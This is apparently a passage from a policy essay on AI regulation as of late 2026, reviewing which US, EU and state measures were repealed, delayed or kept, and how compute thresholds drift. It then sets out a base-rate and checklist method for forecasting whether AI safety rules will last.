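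Other evidence is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, although today's models are much stronger. State officials who study AI don't seem panicked either. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analyses reports by 18 state committees and finds that they stressed benefits more than risks and often discussed risks only briefly.

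Part of the difficulty is that the public has several separate fears about AI. Sexual images made with AI have already harmed people, so "panic" is a poor word for that concern. Opponents of data centres, the large computing sites that AI needs, mostly object to their use of power, water and land, which is measurable. The fear of losing control of AI is mainly about the future, so nobody can yet check whether it is exaggerated.

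### What happened to the main measures

These are the main measures and their position in early December 2026:

| Measure | Adopted | Main content | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Safety reports on the largest models, and many tasks for federal agencies | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Duty to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI | Repealed in May 2026 before it took effect |
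| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | June 2024 | Risk management, documentation and human oversight | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | June 2024 | Documentation for all, and risk assessment for the most powerful | In force, with stronger enforcement |
| US chip-export "diffusion" rule | January 2025 | Limits on sales of AI chips to most countries | Rescinded in May 2025 |
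| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | May 2025 | Ban on publishing sexual images of people without consent | In force |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | October 2025 | Protections for users of companion chatbots, especially minors | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Similar to SB 53 | Due to start in January 2027 |
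| Colorado replacement law | May 2026 | Notices, explanations and human review | Due to start in January 2027 |
| EU bans on two kinds of sexual material | July 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make it | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary safety teams and outside audits | First deadline on 31 December 2026 |

President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. The Commerce Department issued the diffusion rule a week before Biden left office, and chip makers objected to it. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

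### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's 2024 Act covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place to live. Developers and users of these systems had to assess their likely impact, warn the attorney general about problems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis criticised the Act as too complex when he signed it.

The start date moved from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. xAI then sued, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce the Act until the court had ruled on xAI's request to block it. Legislators then introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May.

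Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Companies must still tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If they refuse someone, they must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the person can ask them to correct wrong data or have a human reconsider.

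Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The law will become stricter when that requirement expires, unless it is changed before then. Similarly, stricter privacy rules apply again when the EU's exemption for scanning messages expires.

The 2024 Act will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). We therefore can't know whether it would have reduced discrimination, or whether its repeal corrected a mistake or removed an effective rule.

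### The EU's delay and its two new bans

The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties start in stages. Its strictest rules for ordinary products apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety features in machinery. The first of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. Rules for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The law attributes the delay to late technical standards, which companies need in order to comply, and to national authorities not being ready. This explanation is credible, since a company can't easily comply with an unfinished standard. But the law also narrowed the definition of a safety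 component, so fewer products will face the high-risk rules when they start.

The same law added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. The bans followed an outcry in early 2026 after users of xAI's chatbot Grok turned photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures. They cover "nudification" apps, and also general image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company has not taken reasonable precautions, such as filters or training the system to refuse. Users break the law only if they use a system to make such material. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

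### Frontier laws and chatbot laws

California legislators first tried to make AI developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law does not let officials stop a release.

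In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law and drop that ban.

Lawmakers began to treat chatbots for minors as a separate subject after parents sued companies over teenagers' suicides. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which users talk to as friends or partners, to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to software. Newsom signed it in October 2025 and on the same day vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using many companion chatbots. He said the stricter bill might end up banning minors from using the products at all.

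### Federal pressure on the states

Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a spending bill. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* attributes the defeat partly to child safety groups, who warned that the moratorium would remove state protections before Congress had replaced them.

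Trump returned to the idea that December in an executive order directing his advisers to work with Congress on a law that would override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. According to DC Journal, the order exempted state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI. According to the law firm Proskauer, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to pass such a law by the end of the year. Congress had not done so by early December.

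The administration has also put direct pressure on states. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that White House officials intervened against a Tennessee bill on the most advanced AI models, and legislators then gutted it. A broad AI liability bill in Missouri faced opposition because it could have cost the state $900 million in federal broadband money. Child protection bills on companion chatbots went ahead.

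The White House has since offered to accept federal laws on children's online safety, deepfakes and age checks in return for blocking state AI laws, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026). Free speech groups object to the package. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a separate bipartisan draft in the House would override state laws for only three years.

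Despite this pressure, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to continue.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*, so the accord's name does not mean that it covers only superhuman systems.

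Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make the agreement more specific than the promises seven companies made to President Biden in July 2023, which included outside testing but no dates. Nobody can yet say whether the companies will comply or, until the standards exist, what the auditors will check.

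### Whether narrow rules do better than broad ones

The table lists four broad measures that governments revoked, repealed or postponed, and several narrow rules they added about sexual images and children. Luccioni and LaCroix mention another narrow rule, a 2026 British law aimed at AI models that generate child abuse images. They also report that Canada's general AI bill failed after critics objected that it did not define the "high-impact systems" it was supposed to govern.

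Politicians trying to avoid blame would produce this pattern. Opponents can easily accuse a politician who votes against a ban on child abuse images of siding with abusers. Few voters would notice a vote to postpone impact assessments, and the people the assessments might have helped will never know. Drafting probably matters too, since a legislature can define a forbidden picture more precisely than a "high-risk" system.

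Several measures do not fit the pattern. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became law, although they address catastrophic risk, which has no identifiable victims so far. The EU kept its duties on developers of general-purpose models and gave its AI Office, which supervises them, new enforcement powers. These include daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover, according to an independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Other broad duties started on time in August 2026, including telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Existing image and text generators, however, had until December to mark their output as artificial. South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026, though the government suspended its fines for at least a year.

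In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would place a broad duty on developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not yet published the text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. The bill would also override state AI laws, so it could remove some broad state duties while creating a federal one.

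Narrow rules can also fail. The chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed was meant to protect children, whom politicians like to be seen protecting, but it would have restricted a product that many children already used.

The number of businesses a rule affects may explain these outcomes better than its breadth. Colorado's Act and the EU's high-risk duties would have applied to thousands of employers, banks and hospitals, most of which do not think of themselves as AI companies. SB 53 places its main duties on a few developers with annual revenue above $500 million, some of which already published safety plans. Large companies have little reason to fight a law that mostly requires what they already do.

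Timing is another possible explanation. Colorado's Act, the diffusion rule and the EU's high-risk duties had yet to take effect when officials withdrew or postponed them, so few people had built jobs or products around them. But the EU's amending law also weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025, which required companies to make sure that staff understand AI. Companies now have to take steps to support staff knowledge but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level. The independent guide lists this change, although according to the same guide the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

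That change helps to separate the two explanations. The training duty and the duties on general-purpose models were both already in force. The EU weakened the training duty, which applied to every company that makes or uses AI, but kept the duties on general-purpose models, which applied to far fewer companies. This is one comparison within one law, but it suggests that the number of companies affected matters even after a rule has taken effect.

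These measures are among the best known, so studying only them creates the same selection bias as studying only famous panic laws. More than 130 state laws on AI existed by 2024, according to Migineishvili and colleagues, and a fair test would follow all of them. Many cities and states, including San Francisco in October 2026, have also paused data centre construction, but nobody has yet measured how long these pauses last.

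### How compute thresholds drift

Several AI laws use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training to determine whether they cover it, because developers can estimate this number before training starts. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Biden's order used 10^26, and so do the California and New York laws.

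These numbers are subject to policy drift, like the 512-bit limit on exported encryption. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 operations today needs 36 times fewer two years later:

| Years later | Operations needed for the same result | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
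|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | At the limit | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | No | No |

The result falls below the EU's lower limit after about 15 months. The law's text doesn't change, but developers can soon stay below the threshold and still build a model with the abilities that worried legislators.

The real drift could be faster or slower, because sixfold is an average across many tasks. Growing computing budgets also push models the other way. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that the leading models' training compute has doubled about every six months. If a company's spending kept pace, its newest models would soon pass any fixed limit. A law could then cover the companies that spend most and miss a smaller one that reaches the same abilities later with less computing.

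However, even the leading companies may not exceed the limit. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders may have thought the thresholds covered more models than they did.

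California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on each new model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. If a Claude model stays below that number by this count, Anthropic does not have to publish a report on it. Anthropic publishes detailed reports anyway, but a less careful developer might not.

Unchanged wording can also come to cover more than lawmakers intended. In October 1986, Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to punish hackers who broke into sensitive systems. In 1996 it extended the Act to almost any computer connected to the internet. According to Dickinson, office computers and smartphones then made the ban on "exceeding authorised access" apply, on some readings, to an employee who checked social media at work. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, by 6 to 3, in the case of a police officer who had looked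 up a licence plate for private reasons.

Dickinson uses this history to argue against laws written for one technology. It could also support letting officials revise such laws more easily. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament and can classify a model below the limit as a systemic risk. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. Only the legislature can change the number, as with the gram thresholds for crack.

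When Biden signed his order, no model was publicly known to have reached its threshold of 10^26 operations, so Luccioni and LaCroix seem to go too far in considering the threshold outdated almost immediately. But they sensibly propose a remedy modeled on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, under which expert panels regularly reviewed the science and proposed amendments.

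Regulators could also measure what a model can do instead of what it took to train. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested basing limits on how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objected that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. Direct tests of dangerous abilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but developers can run them only after building at least part of the model.

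## How to forecast which AI safety measures will stay regardless of effect

Most AI rules are too new for anyone to know which will last. A forecaster can still estimate the odds by starting from a base rate, meaning how often comparable policies lasted, and adjusting it for the features that kept earlier rules in place or brought them down. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a question that will have a definite answer on a definite date.
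2. Choose a base rate and convert it into a chance of surviving until that date.
3. Adjust that chance for the measure's features.
4. Estimate the chance that the measure doesn't work, and the chance that it would stay anyway.
5. Record the forecast, and score it when the date arrives.

### Writing a question that can be settled

"Will California's AI safety law last?" is too vague to have a definite answer. A usable question specifies the jurisdiction, the date and the meaning of "in force", because a law can be in force in one sense and not in another. The federal standard for the Clipper chip stayed on the books until 2015, almost twenty years after the project ended. Colorado's AI Act was on the books until its repeal, but for part of that time nobody could enforce it. Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that a court blocked enforcement three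 days after the Justice Department intervened against the Act. A compute threshold can also be fully enforced but stop covering the models that worried legislators, if those models come to use less compute than the threshold.

*Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, from the research organisation RAND's Forecasting Initiative, is a good example of a precise question. Forecasters estimated the probability that a law substantively regulating AI would pass before 1 January 2026. A qualifying law had to name AI explicitly and create binding requirements. Executive orders, general privacy laws and research funding did not count. RAND also explained that the TAKE IT DOWN Act would not qualify, because it regulates the publication of images, not AI systems. President Trump signed that Act in May 2025, so a vaguer question could have had two defensible answers. The crowd's final forecast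 was 1 per cent, and no qualifying law passed.

Whether an event counts towards a forecast can also depend on its timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters estimated when the US, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

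Forecasters should say in advance which amendments would count as the end of a rule, because European legislatures often modify laws shortly after passing them, as Brenner and Fazekas note in *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* It is also worth recording what one expects separately from what one would like. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which surveyed experts on European AI policy, found tension between the policies they thought probable and the ones they thought desirable.

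### Base rates and the arithmetic of survival

The records of past policies give very different starting points:

| Comparable policies | Average chance of ending each year | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| State policies that narrowly won a referendum | 0.2% | 98% |
| Executive orders, under the next president | 3% | 74% |
| Federal agencies | 3.8% | 68% |
| AI statutes adopted from 2023 to 2025 | 8% | 43% |

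The last row is a rough count of the best-known measures. Legislatures had adopted seven sets of statutory duties by the end of 2025, counting the EU Act's rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models separately. By December 2026 the seven had existed for a combined total of about 12 years, and one, Colorado's, had ended. One more repeal would have doubled the rate, and so would counting the EU's postponed duties as ended.

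The legal form of a rule helps a forecaster choose between these rows, but it does not always determine how long the rule lasts. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, compares cases from several countries and concludes that a measure's form decides how long it lasts. Rights of challenge that rested on an administrative order were quick to create and easy to revoke, while those in statutes took longer to create but lasted. However, Colorado's statute ended before it took effect, and the same study found that disclosure rules created by executive action had survived changes of administration.

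Most policies face a higher risk in their early years, so one yearly rate is rarely enough. Suppose a measure has a 10 per cent chance of ending in each of its first three years and a 2 per cent chance in each of the next seven. Its chance of lasting ten years is:

0.9^3 × 0.98^7 = 0.729 × 0.868 = 0.63, or 63 per cent

The early rate affects the result most. Doubling it from 10 to 20 per cent lowers the result to 44 per cent, while doubling the later rate from 2 to 4 per cent lowers it only to 55 per cent. With the original rates, the chance of lasting five years is 70 per cent.

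### Staying without working

Survival is only part of lock-in. The chance that a measure is both ineffective and still in force is:

P(ineffective) × P(stays, given that it is ineffective)

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a measure doesn't work. If it works, it has a 69 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and if it doesn't, 54 per cent. The weighted average is the 63 per cent above. The chance that the measure is ineffective and still in force after ten years is 0.40 × 0.54, or about 22 per cent.

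By the same numbers, we learn little about whether a rule works from its survival. Among measures like this that last ten years, about a third (22 out of 63) don't work, compared with 40 per cent at the start. Measures that work are 15 points more likely to survive here than those that don't, and the size of this gap shows how much survival depends on whether a measure works. Ragusa's finding that Congress rarely repeals laws because they work badly suggests that the real gap is often smaller.

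### A checklist from the earlier cases

Eight features of the earlier cases seem to have affected how long rules lasted. The simplest way to use them is to add or subtract one point for each:

| Feature | Add a point | Subtract a point |
|---|---|---|
| Veto points | Ending the measure takes a new law | One office, company or association can drop it |
| Organised losers from repeal | Agencies, firms or professions would defend it | Organised groups mainly oppose it |
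| Embedding | Companies build it into products, standards or trade practice | |
| Blocked evidence | It makes its own effects harder to study | |
| Default at expiry | | It ends unless someone renews it |
| Courts | | It restricts speech that adults have a right to |
| Private code | Companies enforce it themselves | |
| Attention | Few people are affected or think about it | It restricts something millions of people do |

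A score above zero means the measure will probably still be in force after ten years. The equal weights are crude, but a few dozen famous cases are not enough to estimate more precise ones. The checklist also leaves out events after adoption. For example, LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) reports that repeals become less likely as the House and Senate move further apart in their views.

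### Testing the checklist on past cases

| Measure | Reasons to stay | Reasons to end | Prediction | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol prohibition, 1920 | New law needed | Opponents, many affected | Ends (−1) | In force |
| Comics Code, 1954 | Defenders, trade practice, private code | Easy to drop, many affected | Stays (+1) | In force |
| Cannabis in Schedule I, 1970 | New law needed, defenders, blocked evidence, few affected | | Stays (+4) | In force |
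| DARE, 1983 | Defenders, little attention | Easy to drop | Stays (+1) | In use |
| Crack penalties, 1986 | New law needed, few affected | | Stays (+2) | In force |
| 40-bit export limit, 1992 | Built into products, little attention | Easy to drop, opponents | Ends (0) | Ended |
| Clipper chip, 1993 | | Easy to drop, opponents | Ends (−2) | Ended |
| Wiretap law (CALEA), 1994 | New law needed, defenders, built into products, little attention | | Stays (+4) | In force |
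| Game ratings, 1994 | Defenders, trade practice, private code | Easy to drop | Stays (+2) | In use |
| Decency Act's indecency ban, 1996 | New law needed | Opponents, courts, many affected | Ends (−2) | Ended |
| COPA, 1998 | New law needed | Opponents, courts | Ends (−1) | Blocked |
| COPPA, 1998 | New law needed, built into products, little attention | | Stays (+3) | In force |
| Library filters (CIPA), 2000 | New law needed, built into products, little attention | Opponents, courts | Stays (+1) | In force |
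| Section 215, 2001 | New law needed, defenders, blocked evidence, little attention | Expiry date | Stays (+3) | In force |
| California game law, 2005 | New law needed | Opponents, courts, many affected | Ends (−2) | Ended |
| South Korean curfew, 2011 | New law needed | Opponents, many affected | Ends (−1) | In force |

The checklist gets 14 of the 16 right. Both mistakes are restrictions on something many people did, which the checklist predicted would end. They did end, but alcohol prohibition lasted 13 years and the South Korean curfew slightly more than ten. The checklist may therefore be better at predicting whether a rule will end than when.

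This result is much less impressive than it looks. Eleven of the 16 measures lasted ten years, so predicting that all of them would stay gets 11 right. Using only exposure to the courts gets 13 right, as does using only whether a measure had organised opponents. The other features add very little in this sample.

Hindsight is a bigger problem, because these cases suggested the features and the author assigned the points already knowing what happened. In 1992, for example, few people could have foreseen that web software would include the export limits. Four of the correct predictions would flip if their scores changed by a single point, which would leave only ten right. The sample also has selection bias because it consists of famous cases.

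A fairer test would use laws that played no part in designing the checklist. LegBranch lists the Chinese Exclusion Acts among the major laws that Congress repealed in the 1940s. The first, in 1882, grew out of alarm about immigrant workers. It had to be renewed after ten years, but trade unions supported it and it directly affected few voters, so the checklist would have predicted that it would stay. Congress renewed it, later removed the end date, and repealed it only in 1943. The checklist gets this case right, but the law is famous, like the earlier examples. A proper test would need someone who doesn't know the outcomes to score a long list of obscure laws.

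### What markets and experts offer

Forecasters have mostly asked whether new AI laws will pass. In March 2026, traders on the play-money site Manifold put the chance that Congress would pass a law overriding state AI rules by 3 January 2027 at 24 per cent, down from 38 per cent in November 2025 (*Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*). Even a narrow override would count. In another Manifold market, traders in December 2025 put the chance of a federal moratorium taking effect before 2030 at 34 per cent, though only a much broader ban on state rules would count.

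Prediction market prices are a reasonable first guess at whether a federal AI safety law will pass, but one confident trader can move them. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* showed 28 per cent in mid-May 2026. By 30 May the price was 13 per cent, according to Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*. Total trading had grown only from about $98,000 to about $99,000, so a small amount of money had more than halved the price. On another exchange, Kalshi, the price was 17 per cent in early June, after total trading of about $7,000, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*

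Nobody seems to run a prediction market on whether an existing AI safety law will still be in force in several years. The closest question is Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025), on whether a court would block any part of California's SB 53.

Experts may not forecast this well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites political scientist Philip Tetlock's long-running study, in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. The paper also notes that averaging many people's predictions improves them considerably. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* found that political scientists consistently overestimated the probability of bad events. People who worry about lock-in may likewise overestimate the chance that bad rules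 will stay.

Ragusa's forecasts for the 2025–26 Congress are a rare example of predictions by an expert on repeals. Ragusa expected the clean energy law, the chip factory law and President Obama's health insurance law to survive with modest changes. All three are still in force, but after the cuts to the energy tax credits, the forecast looks too optimistic about how much would remain. The forecasts can't be scored exactly because Ragusa gave no percentages.

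Simple statistical models also have trouble forecasting how laws spread during an alarm. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) assumed that laws spread from state to state along a smooth S-shaped curve. The model did badly on "stand your ground" laws, which broaden the right to use force in self-defence. These laws spread very slowly after the first one in 1994, and then many states passed one at about the same time in 2006. For laws controlling the ingredients of methamphetamine, data from the first five states produced a better forecast than data from the first ten, probably because the next 15 states acted in a single year.

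### Five forecasts for the end of 2031

The figures in this part are the author's own estimates of the chance that each measure will be in force on 31 December 2031. Two of the measures depend on whether Congress overrides state laws on the most advanced AI. The author puts the chance of an override by that date at 35 per cent, close to the Manifold prices, because both the Senate negotiators' plan and a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan include one.

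**Age checks for chatbots.** No federal law requires these checks yet. According to a trader's comment on Manifold, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would require them, in May 2026. The forecast therefore assumes that a state or federal law takes effect by the end of 2028, and estimates whether officials can still enforce it three years later. Such a law would score zero. It would be hard to remove because Congress or a state legislature would have to repeal it and companies would build the checks into their products, but it would also affect millions of users and face a First Amendment challenge. Age-check firms and chatbot companies would lobby on opposite sides.

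The courts are the main risk. The Supreme Court allowed age checks for pornography in 2025, but chatbots discuss almost everything, including much that minors have a right to read. A 65 per cent chance of surviving the courts, followed by a 3 per cent risk of repeal in each of three years, gives a 59 per cent chance that the measure will still be in force. A Supreme Court ruling on age limits for social media would change this estimate more than anything else.

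**Marking AI-generated content.** Since August 2026 the EU has required companies to make their generators mark output as artificial. This rule scores +3, because repeal would need the agreement of Parliament and the governments, companies build the marks into their software, and few voters think about them. The score justifies halving the early risk to 5 per cent a year. With a risk of 2 per cent a year after that, the rule has an 82 per cent chance of staying. The compliance deadline is also a small sign of political support. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes a draft that gave some companies until February 2027 to comply, but the final law gave existing generators only until December 2026. Another EU simplification law that covered this duty would lower the forecast.

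**Outside audits of frontier developers.** Six companies promised in September to hire outside auditors, but nothing binds them to continue. The question is whether at least four of them will still use outside auditors to check their safety controls, under that promise or a law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the Obernolte and Trahan draft would require twice-yearly audits of four leading developers, but House Democrats rejected it within hours. If there is a 30 per cent chance of such a law by 2031, and companies would comply 90 per cent of the time, the law adds 27 percentage points to the probability that the audits stay.

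Without a law, the voluntary audits might face a 10 per cent risk of ending each year until a new president takes office in January 2029, and 20 per cent a year after that, because the next administration will have less reason to defend this one's agreement. That gives them a 41 per cent chance of surviving without a law, and 56 per cent overall. The audits would be more likely to last if customers or insurers started to require them.

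**Compute thresholds.** California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The claim being forecast is that the same number will still define which models the law, or a federal replacement, covers. A rule that few people notice and that only a new law can change would normally score +2 and become stable after three years. But a state agency must recommend updates every year from 2027, so the question will keep coming up, and the estimate therefore keeps the risk at 10 per cent throughout. Assuming a 30 per cent chance that an overriding federal law would adopt the same number, the claim has a 49 per cent chance of being true. The agency's first recommendation, and whether legislators act on it, will be strong evidence of whether the number will last.

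**Developer transparency reports.** SB 53 also requires large developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models. This scores +3, because repeal would need a new law, some companies published such documents before they had to, and few people are affected. The California duty alone would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving. If Congress overrides it, the estimate assumes a 70 per cent chance that the new law will keep some duty to publish, which lowers the total to 78 per cent. The law could also be challenged in court. State of AI, an annual review of the field, named the California and Colorado laws as possible first targets of the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws, and the department has since intervened against Colorado's.

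Changing one input at a time shows how uncertain these figures are:

| Measure | Input | Central estimate | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks for chatbots | Chance of surviving the courts | 65%: forecast 59% | 45%: forecast 41% | 85%: forecast 78% |
| Marking AI content | Yearly risk in the first three years | 5%: forecast 82% | 10%: forecast 70% | 2%: forecast 90% |
| Outside audits | Chance of a law requiring them | 30%: forecast 56% | 10%: forecast 46% | 60%: forecast 71% |
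| Compute threshold | Yearly chance that California changes the number | 10%: forecast 49% | 20%: forecast 32% | 5%: forecast 61% |
| Transparency reports | Chance that a federal override keeps a duty to publish | 70%: forecast 78% | 30%: forecast 64% | 90%: forecast 85% |

The pessimistic and optimistic forecasts give rough probability ranges. For transparency reports, the content of a federal law matters more than whether one passes. Raising the chance of an override from 35 to 60 per cent lowers the forecast only from 78 to 75 per cent.

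### Which of the five may stay without working

The next step needs a test of failure for each measure, chosen before the results are in. The tests and probabilities below are also the author's:

| Measure | Counts as ineffective if | Chance of that | Stays if it works | Stays if it doesn't | Ineffective and in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks for chatbots | Children's use falls by less than a quarter | 60% | 61% | 58% | 35% |
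| Marking AI content | Under half of AI images on large platforms carry a readable mark | 60% | 86% | 80% | 48% |
| Outside audits | No audit leads a company to change or delay a release | 50% | 58% | 54% | 27% |
| Compute threshold | A model below the limit matches covered models on dangerous abilities | 80% | 57% | 47% | 38% |
| Transparency reports | No report leads to an official inquiry or better safeguards | 40% | 79% | 76% | 30% |

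On these estimates, nearly two of the five measures would be both ineffective and in force at the end of 2031, assuming that a chatbot law passes. Marking AI content is the most likely to be both. Anyone can crop the mark out of an image or run a freely downloadable model without the marking step, and almost nobody has a strong reason to campaign against the rule. If the rule's chance of being ineffective were 30 per cent, its figure in the last column would fall from 48 to 24 per cent.

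Age checks have a high chance of failing, given that most Australian under-16s still used restricted platforms three months after the age limit took effect, and many Chinese minors borrowed adults' accounts. The compute threshold is the most likely to fail, because algorithmic progress lowers the computing needed for a given ability. But its chance of surviving depends most on whether it works, because the yearly recommendations give legislators a regular opportunity to act on evidence.

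The estimates of effectiveness are less reliable than the estimates of survival because they have no base rate. Nobody has kept a long record of how often technology rules achieve their aims.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the square of the difference between a forecast's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, one that was certain but wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. RAND's crowd gave a 1 per cent chance to a federal AI law that didn't pass, so it scored 0.01², or 0.0001.

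A forecast's score can depend heavily on when it was made. Good Judgment Open asked whether New York's RAISE Act would become law before 7 February 2026, and the crowd's forecast rose from 31 to 59 per cent in a single day. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, so the earlier forecast has a squared error of (1 − 0.31)², or 0.48, and the later one 0.17. Forecasters should therefore date each estimate and compare it with others from the same day. A Metaculus question by Schoenegger (2021) on when the EU AI Act would pass closed with a community date of 30 May 2024, only nine days off, but Parliament had already approved the text in March, which made the date easier to predict.

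Scoring these five forecasts alone will give little evidence of how good they are. Even if every probability were exactly right, their expected average score would be 0.21, barely better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50 per cent. Two of them also depend on the same federal law, so they could easily be wrong together. Scoring would be much more informative with dozens of questions that settle each year, such as whether each state's AI law is still enforceable on 31 December 2027. A forecaster should score the chance of staying in the table's last column only for measures that fail their test.

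### If AI progress is very fast

Base rates from drug laws and federal agencies may be useless if AI changes society within a few years. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI could make its course branch or reverse, and treats historical comparisons only as rough guides. Fast progress could also bring disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The median expert also gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies about a 31 per cent chance by then. Some forecasters expected warning events like this to lead to protective laws.

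This is a good reason for wider ranges, but the base rates are still useful. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that AI progress makes past experience useless, in which case a forecaster would give any measure a 50 per cent chance of lasting. The forecast for marking AI content would fall from 82 to 69 per cent, which is still well above 50.

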